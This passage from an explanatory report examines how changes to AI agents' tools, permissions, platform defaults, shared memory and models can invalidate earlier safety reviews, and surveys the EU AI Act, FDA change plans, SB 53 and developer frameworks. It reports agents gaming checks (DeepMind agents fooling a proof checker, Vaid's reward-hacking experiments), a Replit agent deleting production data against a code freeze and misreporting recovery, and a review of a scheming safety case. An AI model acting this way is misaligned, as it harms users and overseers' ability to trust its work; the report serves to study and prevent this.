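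Liu and colleagues measured the effect on agents by having a language model rewrite 123 servers in ways that resembled the real updates, then testing 12 models on 201 tasks with the old and new versions. GPT-5.4 did 13.7% worse on the changed tools and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did 14.4% worse. Adding or modifying tools caused most of the decline, while removing redundant ones had almost no effect. One of the changes only added a minimum-price setting to a tool that looked up train tickets. These results suggest that a deployer should not assume a well-meant improvement to a tool is safe for its agent, although a failed task is not necessarily a harmful one.

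Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the official public registry of MCP servers for 89 days. Over 30 days, 11.9% of the records changed in some way, but only 3.3% of the descriptions did. These descriptions are summaries of at most 100 characters. Bharti did not observe the tool lists that servers send to clients, so the figures give only a loose idea of what an agent would encounter. If an agent uses ten typical servers and their changes are independent, the chance that at least one record changes within a month is

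1 − (1 − 0.119)¹⁰ ≈ 72%.

For the descriptions alone it is about 29%.

The 5% of servers that changed most often accounted for 61% of the changes. About 1.5% of records changed on a typical day, which would add up to 36% in a month if each change affected a different server. The measured figure was only a third of that because so many of the changes were to the same servers. Bharti found that rechecking only the 5% of servers with the most past changes would catch about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions changed next, because most of the others had never changed their descriptions before.

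Bharti recommends checking a hash instead. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and in practice any edit to the text produces a different one. A deployer could store a hash of each approved tool definition, have the client compare it with the current definition's hash before every call, and block the tool after a mismatch until somebody reviews the new definition. This is much like Leveson's signpost, and a computer can monitor it. NHI Mgmt Group's *What breaks when AI agents trust MCP tools after a single approval?* suggests also tying the approval to the tool's host and version. *ETDI* proposes stronger protection that combines tool definitions with OAuth, a common standard for granting software access, and checks each tool against a policy.

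A hash of the tool's definition would not detect the extra line in postmark-mcp if the name, description and schema stayed the same. When a tool runs on the deployer's own computers, the deployer can refuse updates until someone reviews the code. The deployer usually can't inspect the code of a tool that runs on someone else's server, so it would be safer to limit what the tool receives and where it can send that data.

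### Permissions and platform defaults

One administrator can change the permissions of many agents at once. *Agent tool governance*, from the software-development platform GitLab, describes a test feature that lets administrators choose, for each tool, whether an agent may use it freely, must ask the user first, or cannot use it. The owner of a top-level group sets rules for every project without its own, and a project's own rule must be at least as strict as the group's.

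Suppose a group has 200 projects, 30 of which have their own rule for a tool that deletes files (the numbers are invented). If the group's owner switches that tool from asking first to running freely, the agents in the other 170 projects lose an approval step that their reviews may have relied on. The people responsible for those projects changed nothing themselves and might not know about the switch. Reviewers should also check the tool's initial setting, because GitLab's documentation lists "Always Ask" as the default for tools that write or delete but also states that a tool with no rule at any level is always allowed.

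A platform can change an agent's behaviour without altering any permission. Companies use Snowflake, a data platform, to build agents that answer questions from company records. Users of the same agent may have access to different tools. Until 2 September 2026, a run stopped with an error if the user lacked access to even one of the agent's main types of tool. Since then, according to Snowflake, the agent answers with whichever tools the user can access and warns about each missing one.

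Snowflake points out that the change grants no additional access, and gives good reasons for making it. One missing permission no longer blocks an answer that the other tools could provide, and a company doesn't need a separate agent for each group of users. A reviewer worried about leaks could reasonably conclude that nothing important had changed.

But an earlier review may have relied on the run stopping when a tool was unavailable. For example, an agent that recommends suppliers might have one tool that searches past purchases and another that searches a list of suppliers the company has barred after safety violations. The reviewers might have considered the deviation "no access to the barred list" and recorded no action because the run would fail without that tool. Under the new default, a user without access to the list could receive a recommendation based only on past purchases, and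 it may name a barred supplier. This example is an inference from how the new default works, not a reported incident. Even under the old behaviour, an agent with access to the list might not have searched it.

In this example the agent becomes more dangerous by losing a tool, although reviewers are more likely to worry about it gaining one.

Snowflake published a notice explaining how to keep the old behaviour. A deployer has to choose the setting for each agent, because there is no account-wide switch. No one can edit an agent version after a deployer has committed it, but a version that leaves the setting blank will still behave differently, because a blank now means the new default. To keep the old behaviour, the deployer would have to create a new version. Software that relied on the old error to detect missing permissions also needs changing, or the warning may never reach the user.

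### Replit: a safeguard that was missing from the start

The best-known accident involving an agent's permissions was probably not caused by a change. In July 2025 an agent on Replit, a service for building software with AI, deleted data from the production database of a user named Lemkin. A production database holds a working application's live data. The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never be possible.

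heise online's *Artificial intelligence* explains that Replit was using the same database for previews, testing and production. Lemkin's application was a demonstration, though the deleted data was real and he lost about 100 hours of work. His instructions had included a code freeze, but an instruction is a weak safeguard when the agent still has permission to delete.

No later change to a tool or permission seems to have invalidated an earlier conclusion. A basic hazard analysis before launch would have shown that a destructive command run by the agent could reach live data. Better change reviews would therefore not have helped much. SaaStr describes the single database as not secure enough for any serious commercial application, which is also a criticism of the original design.

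Replit responded by separating the development and production databases. As of December 2026, Replit says its agent can read production data through a copy but cannot modify it. The agent's changes to the structure of the development database, such as deleting a column, can still reach production when the user publishes the application. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test them on a copy, and applies them only after the user approves.

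This arrangement is much stronger, but future reviewers will have new assumptions to check. For example, a user can add another database connection to an application's stored credentials. If the agent can write to live data through that connection, a review that relied on Replit's separation would be out of date.

### Other agents and stored memory

An agent may also behave differently because of what it reads from other agents. In September 2026, The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* described about 100 agents at Google DeepMind trying to prove mathematical conjectures. One discovered that the proof checker would accept a false proof if the agent first redefined the symbols in the statement. It saved this trick in its memory for future runs. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the false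 proofs. By 12.43 the group had "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

The checking program was faulty from the start, so a better original review might have prevented this. The library and the memory made its effects much worse. Fixing the checker alone would have stopped new false proofs of this kind but left the old ones in the library and the trick in the agent's memory.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested this kind of influence in 17 preregistered experiments with six main models and 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions prohibited code that treated particular test inputs specially and required agents to report a task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it used such prohibited code to pass the faulty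 test.

In the first experiment, agents worked alone and 7% cheated. In the second, agents worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' code that showed whether each submission was accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

The team did not cause all of this difference. In the first round, with the record still empty, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to an added sentence telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Even working alone, 30 of 68 agents cheated when given that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and were not given it. A later experiment with the same model allows a fairer comparison because it varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record.

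| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One accepted cheat |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% |

The effect is still very large, but it depends on the model. The 94% figure comes from gpt-5.6-luna alone. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

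Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. Vaid had an AI reviewer read each submission, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Agents who then saw those cheats in the record still cheated 34% of the time. Adding a line stating that an audit had reversed an acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Vaid suggests two explanations. The word "accepted" may act as permission, which would explain why the label matters so much. The record also shows agents a method that works, which would explain why they copied cheats marked as rejected.

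Agents were also influenced by what they had seen earlier in a conversation. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, even though the new record was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference was much smaller, 39% against 32%. Starting a new conversation may therefore remove most of the influence, at least when the notes describe the trick less usefully than the DeepMind agent's memory apparently did.

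Vaid also placed one cheating agent in networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. Some of this gap may arise because neighbours faced the same problem, and some problems make cheating easier. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. All the tasks involved programming with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results do not show how often such cheating would happen in ordinary use.

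Real incidents are harder to interpret. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes OpenAI test agents that found one another's suggestions on a message board. The agents probably had to be looking for a way to cheat to find the board, so those that read it may already have been more inclined to cheat. Vaid avoided this problem by controlling which agents saw a cheat.

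A design-time review of one agent working alone could be accurate and still poorly predict how the agent behaves once it can read its teammates' work, even if the model, the rule against cheating and the agent's permissions to act stay the same. Giving an agent access to a shared record for the first time should therefore count as a change. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and ensuring that other agents' warnings arrive before the acceptance. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one marked as accepted. Nobody has yet tested whether deleting a rejected cheat from the record would stop it from spreading.

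## When laws, company policies and safety cases require a new review of an AI system

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to rank job applicants. The agent reads the applicant database, and a recruiter looks at the ranking and decides whom to reject. Then an administrator gives the agent permission to write to the database so it can update each applicant's status. The agent can now reject people before a recruiter has seen their applications. A careful company would review the agent again, but whether it has to depends on where the company operates, what the agent is for and who made the change.

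### "Substantial modification" in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include recruitment software and the safety components of some regulated products. Before putting such a system on the market, the provider (the company that develops it or sells it under its own name) must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy.

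Under the rule in the European Commission's *Article 43*, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", even if the same deployer simply carries on using it. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines this as a change, made after the system is on the market or in use, that meets both of these conditions:

- the provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment;
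- the change affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or modifies the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

The Act's explanatory text is slightly stricter than its definition. According to the European Commission's *Recital 128*, a system needs a new assessment after any change that "may affect" its compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. An engineer who follows the recital starts a review as soon as an effect is possible, whereas under the definition they could wait until somebody has shown an effect.

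Write access to the applicant database would probably count, because it weakens the recruiter's control over who is rejected. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) gives a similar example of a system that gains the ability to use external tools and act more autonomously. CERRE is a Brussels think tank, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that supported or contributed to the paper's series.

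A deployer that makes a substantial modification becomes the provider of the modified system and must do the new assessment itself. This is a heavy consequence for changing one setting, but for recruitment software the assessment is internal, with no outside body involved. The EU's general guide to product rules, which CERRE summarises, also lets a company reuse tests of anything the modification did not affect.

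### Changes the provider planned

The exemption for planned changes is potentially large. Under Article 43, a change to a system that continues to learn in use is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation. The exemption in Article 3 is broader, since its definition of substantial modification excludes anything "foreseen or planned" in the initial assessment. A provider of recruitment software could therefore state in that assessment that customers may give the agent write access. This would be reasonable if the provider had tested the agent with write access and specified which fields it may alter, but the definition does not specify how thoroughly the provider must examine a foreseen change. CERRE notes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the initial assessment, because this determines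 who has to reassess the system later.

A planned change can also undermine the assessment of a different system. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital in which one AI system rates each patient's surgical risk. A second system uses that rating to suggest anaesthetic doses, and a third uses it to set how sensitive its alarms are after the operation. The first system's provider recalibrates it on newer patient data, as its approved plan allows, and its ratings become more accurate. But the other two systems may now receive ratings outside the range on which their providers tested them. The alarm system could become less reliable even though nobody has changed it and no single system has had a substantial modification.

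This is the same problem as in the pump and vessel example, except that a different company is responsible for each part. CERRE points out that the Act does not appear to require someone who modifies a system to tell its original provider. The Act also does not specify how providers and deployers should inform each other of changes in general.

General-purpose agents are harder to fit into the Act. A provider that sells an agent as an office assistant has normally done no conformity assessment for a high-risk use, so there is no baseline for measuring a change. A deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it changes the assistant's intended purpose to a high-risk one, such as recruiting. It is less clear what happens if personnel staff gradually start using the assistant to compare candidates, or if an agent with new tools starts doing so in pursuit of a broader goal. CERRE thinks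 the existing rule is poorly suited to an agent whose purpose emerges from its own behaviour.

### What the July 2026 amendments changed

None of these duties yet applies to the recruiter's agent. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and the high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems classified by their use and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. Under Article 111, the rules will cover most systems already on the market by those dates only if their design later changes significantly. This gives companies a reason to delay improvements or describe them as minor.

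The amendments, published by EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws, did not change the definition of substantial modification or the rule on repeating the assessment. They specify the help that the original provider must give a new provider: technical documentation, disclosure of known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. Suppliers of tools must agree in writing what information and help they will give, unless the tools are released to the public under a free and open-source licence. Many of the tool servers that agents use are released this way, so a deployer may have to find out for itself what a new version does.

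*Article 96* also requires the European Commission to write guidelines on how to apply the rules on substantial modification. CERRE suggests that they list typical changes at four levels: the model, the surrounding system (including tools and instructions), the safeguards, and the organisation. Changes to human oversight would belong in the last group. Such a list would help a deployer more than another definition of "substantial", because an administrator can tell that an agent has gained a tool without having to judge how much the change matters.

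Public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and certain banks and insurers have a separate duty to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27* reproduces the rule that the deployer must update the information if it considers that any element has changed or is out of date. The elements include how people oversee the system, so granting write access should trigger an update. But the duty applies only if the deployer considers that something has changed, and the administrator who granted the access may never have seen the assessment.

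### An American plan for future changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more exact way of exempting planned changes to medical devices. Normally, the maker of an approved or cleared device must return to the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For software that developers retrain regularly, this could mean a new application for every version. In December 2022 Congress allowed makers to submit a predetermined change control plan with the device application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make the changes it describes without applying again.

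The FDA's guidance for AI software, finalised in December 2024, recommends that the maker describe each planned modification and assess the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might interact. It also recommends that the maker set out how it will collect data, retrain, test and release the new version. The FDA therefore reviews the test and the pass mark before anyone knows the result.

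Take an invented program that looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays of adults. Its plan lets the maker retrain it on images from additional brands of X-ray machine. The new version must then find enough of 300 confirmed cases for the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to be at least 90%, without raising more false alarms than before. The retrained program finds 282 of the 300, or 94%. The lower end of the interval is approximately

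0.94 − 1.96 × √(0.94 × 0.06 / 300) ≈ 0.913.

This change is within the plan, so the maker can release it. If the program had found only 276 cases, or 92%, the lower end would have been about 0.889. The maker could not have released the change under the plan, even though the FDA had authorised this type of retraining.

Now suppose hospitals ask for a version that works on children. The maker retrains the program, and it finds 290 of 300 confirmed cases in children. This result is better than before, but the change is outside the plan because the FDA authorised the program only for adults. The maker needs to submit a new application, and the FDA can then ask whether 300 cases are enough and whether they include newborns.

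The American exemption for a replacement in kind depends on a specification that may have been written for another purpose. A change control plan is safer because the maker must specify both the change and the evidence that would justify it. The law also guards against gradual decline in performance. Makers often obtain clearance for a new device by comparing it with an older one, and they must use the version the FDA reviewed, not one the maker later changed under a plan. If each version could be an acceptable one percentage point worse than the last, performance could fall by ten points over ten changes.

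A similar plan for the recruitment agent could allow write access to a "notes" field after a specified test, but not to the field that records rejections. The plan would work less well for changes the provider cannot predict, such as another company rewriting a tool.

### The EU code and California's SB 53

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that develop AI models can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most powerful models, those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has this risk.

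Of all the instruments here, the code has the most detailed triggers. A developer that has signed it must do a full risk assessment before releasing a model, and again if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety has been materially undermined. The code's examples include:

- a material change in the model's capabilities, tendencies or affordances (what its surroundings let it do), for instance through further training or access to additional tools;
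- a material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems;
- serious incidents or near misses involving the model or a similar one;
- new evidence that the earlier tests were inaccurate.

If the developer makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. Developers must also run lighter tests at trigger points defined in advance and update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. These requirements combine the three kinds of trigger used at chemical plants (proposed changes, elapsed time and failed assumptions) and cover new tools explicitly. But a developer will rarely know that a customer has connected the developer's model to a database, and one customer's change is unlikely to be "material" for a model that millions of people use.

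California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties apply to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. A large developer's report must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, such as the risk of the model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident.

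SB 53 does not define "substantially modified". Instead, a large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it decides whether a modification is large enough to need a report, and it must review that framework at least once a year. Outsiders can therefore see and criticise the test. However, one company could count new tools as a modification while another counted only new training, and both could comply with their own frameworks.

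### What three developers have promised

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework for deciding when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. The table compares the triggers in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (as rewritten in February 2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) and DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025).

| Trigger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
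|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gains | A model significantly more capable than those in the last risk report | A plausible chance of reaching a risk threshold that existing safeguards do not address | Meaningful new capabilities or a material rise in performance |
| Elapsed time | A new risk report every three to six months | No fixed interval for retesting a model | Tests at regular intervals |
| New deployment | Public release of a significantly more capable model | A significant change in deployment conditions that makes earlier reports inapplicable | First external release, and some large internal deployments |
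| New tools or permissions | Not a separate trigger | "Significant new features" and more capable agentic systems | Not a separate trigger |

OpenAI's wording is the closest to a rule about tools. It could cover a decision to let an existing model control users' computers, even if the model stayed the same. The other two could also cover this if the tool raised the model's measured capabilities. They are less likely to cover a new permission, because write access lets an agent do more damage without making it better at any test.

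That gap is understandable, since the frameworks are meant for catastrophes such as biological weapons or large cyberattacks, and harm to one company's database is far less severe. But developers also run agents on their own systems, where a new permission could matter a lot. For example, an agent that can edit the code used to monitor other agents is more dangerous than one that can only read it.

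The time limits help with gradual change that nobody proposes, but they rely on assumptions about how fast models improve. DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below its danger levels and assumes that if a model stays under them, the models it develops before the next regular test will not reach the danger levels. This assumption is sensible if progress is steady, but riskier if a single improvement in training or tools can cause a jump in capability.

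### An outside review of DeepMind's safety case

DeepMind has also published a safety case addressing the risk that Gemini 2.5 Pro might scheme, or covertly pursue goals its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026) describes how six people reviewed that safety case for about a day a week over three months. The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind beyond a clarification of the main claim beforehand and comments on a draft.

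DeepMind argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming, because that would require both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation. Tests suggest that the model lacks at least one of these.

Barrett and colleagues found the structure clear and praised DeepMind for publishing it. But they could not tell exactly what system the argument covered. The safety case did not specify:

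- whether "the model" meant the language model alone or also the software around it, its memory, tools and safeguards;
- how autonomously it would work, and whether it could reach the internet, internal systems or stores of program code;
- how many copies would run;
- what would happen when DeepMind updated the model or the software around it;
- whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind or the whole of Google, with about 185,000 employees.

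These omissions make it almost impossible to tell when the safety case has gone out of date. If the original description doesn't state which tools the model has, nobody can show that a new tool is a change. A nuclear plant's owner can apply 10 CFR 50.59 only because it has a safety report to compare each change with.

DeepMind expected its conclusion to hold for immediate successor models over about four months. The reviewers thought this too informal, partly because the argument depends on the model lacking certain abilities, and a company that wants more useful agents is deliberately building some of them. These include planning and situational awareness, which help an agent do ordinary tasks as well as scheme. The reviewers asked for explicit triggers for a new review: model updates, jumps in capability, changes in the scope of deployment and new information about threats. They also wanted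 the safety case to state the model version, deployment context and capability levels it covers, and they wanted DeepMind to collect data on near misses and other operating data that might show the safety case has failed.

The reviewers don't include new tools in their list of example triggers, although they say that updates to surrounding software can shift a model's capabilities. The system definition they demand probably covers tools better than the triggers do, because once the definition lists what the agent can read and write, any addition is visibly outside it.

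The reviewers also questioned whether severe harm requires stealth, citing two accidents caused by ordinary changes. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of over $2 billion in Britain alone. In 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. The CrowdStrike case is a good counterexample because one accepted change did enormous damage without anyone hiding anything. Knight Capital is a weaker one because its loss was less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm.

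They were also unsure whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a release or had published it mainly as research. They judged it by the standard for a release decision, which is right for assessing whether people could rely on it but perhaps harsh for an early research paper.

### A safety case that expects updates

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) assumes that the system will keep changing. It reviews 112 studies and proposes several reusable patterns of argument. One of these, the "continuous-evolution pattern", is for systems whose owners repeatedly update the model, retrain it, refresh its data, alter the software around it or connect new tools.

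After each update, the owner has to support the claim that the system "remains acceptably safe after update U". The pattern combines four things:

1. The owner made the update through a formal change procedure and can reverse it.
2. Safety tests show no statistically significant decline compared with the previous version or another system.
3. Continuing measurements of safety in use stay within limits set in advance.
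4. Records show who checked and approved the revised safety case.

This would have supplied much of what DeepMind's safety case lacked. The update itself triggers a new review, and updates explicitly include new tools. The continuing measurements could also reveal a change a supplier made without notice.

The weakest part of the continuous-evolution pattern is its comparison with the previous version. Suppose an agent takes a harmful action in 1% of tasks before an update and 2% afterwards. If the owner tests each version on 200 tasks, the expected numbers are two and four, so the owner would find no statistically significant decline even though the risk had doubled. Lee and colleagues use a better test in their pattern for systems without a known right answer. The owner must show, with a stated level of confidence, that the new system is not worse by more than a fixed margin. The continuous-evolution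 pattern should use the same test.

Old tests may not exercise a new permission. The recruitment agent could rank applicants as well as before and pass every comparison because none of the tests gave it the chance to reject anyone. The owner would first have to identify what new harm write access makes possible, then write a test for it. Lee and colleagues also did not try this pattern in practice, as their case study, a government system for assessing tenders, uses a different one.

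### Who must review an agent that gains write access?

The table shows how each instrument applies when a deployer gives its agent write access to a database, on the assumption that the AI Act's high-risk rules are already in force.

| Instrument | Must the deployer review the agent again? |
|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk agent | Yes, if the provider had not planned for write access and it affects compliance or the agent's purpose |
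| AI Act, other agents | No, unless the agent now has a high-risk purpose |
| AI Act, fundamental rights assessment | Some deployers must update it if they consider it out of date |
| EU code of practice | No; the model's developer may have to, if the change is material for the model |
| SB 53 | No; its duties fall on developers |
| FDA change control plan | No duty on a hospital as user; the maker needs a new application if the change is significant and outside the plan |
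| Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind frameworks | No; they bind only the developers |
| Continuous-evolution pattern | Yes, but only if the deployer has chosen to use it |

From December 2027, the recruitment agent would probably need a new assessment. An agent that orders stock for a warehouse would not need one, even though with write access it could delete the inventory records or order 10,000 of the wrong part. Under these instruments, the deployer of an ordinary business agent can change its permissions any number of times without a new review.

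The EU's General Data Protection Regulation fills part of the gap. If the database contains personal data and the deployer had to assess the risks under that regulation, the deployer must review the assessment when the risk changes. This rule already applies, and it covers the deployer directly. It wouldn't help with the warehouse, where the likely harm is to the business and its customers' orders.

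### How strict the rules should be

AI companies change their products far more often than chemical companies change their plants, and this is the main argument for light rules. CERRE warns that if regulators treat too many updates as substantial, companies will put off improvements to avoid another assessment. Some of those improvements would make the systems safer. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the AI Act already demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the July amendments mainly provided more time.

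The cost of a thorough review is real. Barrett and colleagues' examination of DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months. Repeating it after monthly updates would take

12 × 4 = 48 person-months a year,

or the full-time work of four people. Google could easily afford this, but a company with 30 employees and one agent could not. The figure is too high for routine updates, since some of the reviewers were learning the method and had to reconstruct information that DeepMind could have supplied. A second review of the same system should take much less time.

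The argument for stricter rules is that a small change can have a large effect. A limit on the length of answers made Anthropic's coding agent worse, and a small change to a permission can remove the only step where a person would have noticed a mistake. Small updates can also add up, so CERRE suggests that the Commission consider a periodic check on whether minor updates have together become a substantial modification, though it wants regulators to weigh the extra work. This would be a lighter version of the revalidation that American chemical plants do every five years, but five years would be far too long for an agent whose tools change every month.

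Much of the disagreement comes from treating every review as a large task. A rule could strictly define when someone must look at a change but let the amount of work that follows vary. Before giving an agent write access, for example, a deployer could have to answer three questions in writing: what the agent could now alter or delete, which earlier conclusions relied on its being unable to do so, and how someone would reverse a mistake. This might take half an hour for the warehouse agent with a good backup and a spending limit. For the recruitment agent, answering the second question would quickly show the deployer that earlier conclusions relied on a recruiter, who no longer makes the decision.

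## Testing whether a changed agent is still covered by its review

A deployer must notice that an agent has write access before it can consider what that access makes possible. For example, an agent might answer employees' questions from a company's private files using a read-only credential. Its design-time review covered a specific model, instructions, tools and that credential. To know later whether the review still applies, the deployer needs a record of all four and a way to detect when the running agent no longer matches that record.

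### Recording the agent that passed its review

| Part | What to record | How to keep it fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version and settings | Request a dated version |
| Instructions | Everything the model receives, including text that the agent software adds | Release changes only from a controlled copy |
| Tools | Name, description, input schema, version and host | Install a fixed version and compare before each call |
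| Permissions | What the credential allows and which actions need a person's approval | Export the settings regularly and compare them |

A program can compare the live agent with this record and, if anything differs, block the agent until somebody reviews the difference or restores the old version. The program should also block the agent if the comparison can't be completed. GitLab applies this principle to its tool rules by giving the agent no tools if the service that checks the rules keeps failing.

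Providers often offer a model under both a general name and a dated one. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) gives the example of "gpt-4o", which the provider can point to a newer version, and "gpt-4o-2024-11-20", which refers to one snapshot. If an agent uses the general name, its behaviour can change without anyone editing its code. Using the dated name usually lets the deployer test a new version before switching.

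A dated model name does not guarantee that the model stays the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) points out that developers and regulators rely on these versions not changing, but outsiders rarely check. Some providers return the probabilities that a model gives to possible next words, and comparing these over time can reveal even a single step of further training. But only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, returned them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) develops tests for users who have no special access. These methods can show that a model has changed, but not whether the change matters to a particular agent.

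For tools, the deployer must also decide which differences should block the agent. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) compared 604 releases of 39 public tool servers. In one release, a tool for running commands gained a setting for choosing the shell, the program that interprets each command. Every old call still worked, so a compatibility check would find nothing wrong. But a company that had written its restrictions on the agent's commands for one shell could no longer rely on them.

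| Ask for approval again when… | Requests on existing tools | Changes that pass without a request |
|---|---|---|
| anything in the definition changes | 2,004 | None that the definition shows |
| the input schema changes | 1,197 | New descriptions |
| old calls might stop working | 617 | 412 that widen what the agent can enter, and new descriptions |
| the schema might allow something new | 645 | New descriptions and stricter schemas |

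Ameur and colleagues propose the rule in the bottom row, which catches all 412 widened schemas with about half as many requests as the rule that reacts to every schema change. This is a good compromise for a company with hundreds of tools, although they worry that even 645 requests could lead people to approve without reading. For the file-reading agent, the strictest rule seems better because it also catches new descriptions, and a deployer with three tools has time to read every change.

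Few products help with this. Ameur and colleagues examined eight clients, toolkits and scanners. They found that six do not ask for approval again when a tool's inputs widen, and could not determine whether the other two do. ChatGPT, which they did not survey, is stricter. According to a reply in *MCP App updates / notification*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, ChatGPT keeps a frozen copy of an approved app's tool definitions until an administrator refreshes and republishes them. It does not alert the administrator when an app needs review.

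### Same description, different behaviour

The program behind a tool can still change after the tool's definition is frozen. According to a reply in *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission*, ChatGPT locks the tool list when a developer submits an app but still sends every call to the developer's live server.

*ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checks whether a tool's answers have changed. When a deployer approves a tool, the program sends it a set of valid inputs and stores the answers, leaving out details such as timestamps. Later it picks some of the same inputs at random, sends them again and compares the answers. Over eleven weeks, 7 of 59 tools from 16 real servers changed their answers even though the researchers had fixed the servers' versions. These changes were not necessarily harmful, but they show that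 a fixed version number is weaker evidence of unchanged behaviour than it seems.

In an experiment with substituted tools, these checks reduced the number of tasks that received corrupted data from 15 of 16 to 9. The agent's success rate was the same with and without the checks, so a deployer who watched only task success would have missed the problem. Two of the substituted tools passed the checks every time because none of the stored inputs reached the part that differed.

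The checks would probably also have missed the postmark-mcp update, since a mail tool that secretly copies each message to its developer can still return the usual reply. Some tools are also awkward to check because running them has real effects, such as sending an email.

### Sorting changes by risk

Once the deployer finds a difference, someone must decide how much work it needs. *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, sorts changes to agents into three tiers.

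| Tier | Examples | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Minor rewording of instructions, logging settings | Automated tests |
| Medium risk | New tool integrations, restructured instructions, adjusted model parameters | Automated tests and review by a colleague |
| High risk | More autonomy, new categories of tool, a new model, altered guardrails | Automated tests and approval by several people, including a technical lead and the business owner |

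The automated tests run before anyone reviews the change, so reviewers spend no time on versions that fail. AWS also recommends returning to the previous version automatically if quality falls after release, and testing every three months that this works.

Most of these categories are easy to apply because an engineer can see that a model is new without predicting its effects. The low tier is less reliable because someone must predict that an edit cannot materially alter the agent's behaviour. Anthropic's limits on answer length looked harmless but made its coding agent worse. The examples also don't clearly cover a wider permission for an existing tool, unless the deployer counts it as more autonomy. It would be safer to put any new ability to write, delete or send in the high tier.

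*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) suggests stricter release checks for high-impact tools and looser ones for read-only assistants. This makes sense as long as the deployer classifies the agent by what it will be able to do after the change. Otherwise the file-reading agent could gain write access under the looser checks for read-only assistants.

A new version can also start by serving only a small share of users, or by running in "shadow" mode, where it processes real requests but its actions do not take effect. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested shadow runs together with compatibility checks, a sandbox trial and rollback in simulated upgrades. No unsafe version went live with these precautions, whereas a system that accepted every update was activating unsafe versions 100% of the time by the fourth round. This is a best case, because the researchers planted faults of the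 kinds their checks look for.

*Recursive Governance* (2026) would go further and suspend an agent after any change of model version until it passes validation again, with no exceptions for the two highest-risk tiers. If the agent calls its model by a general name, a provider's release could then trigger a suspension at any time, which is another reason to use dated versions.

### What repeated tests find

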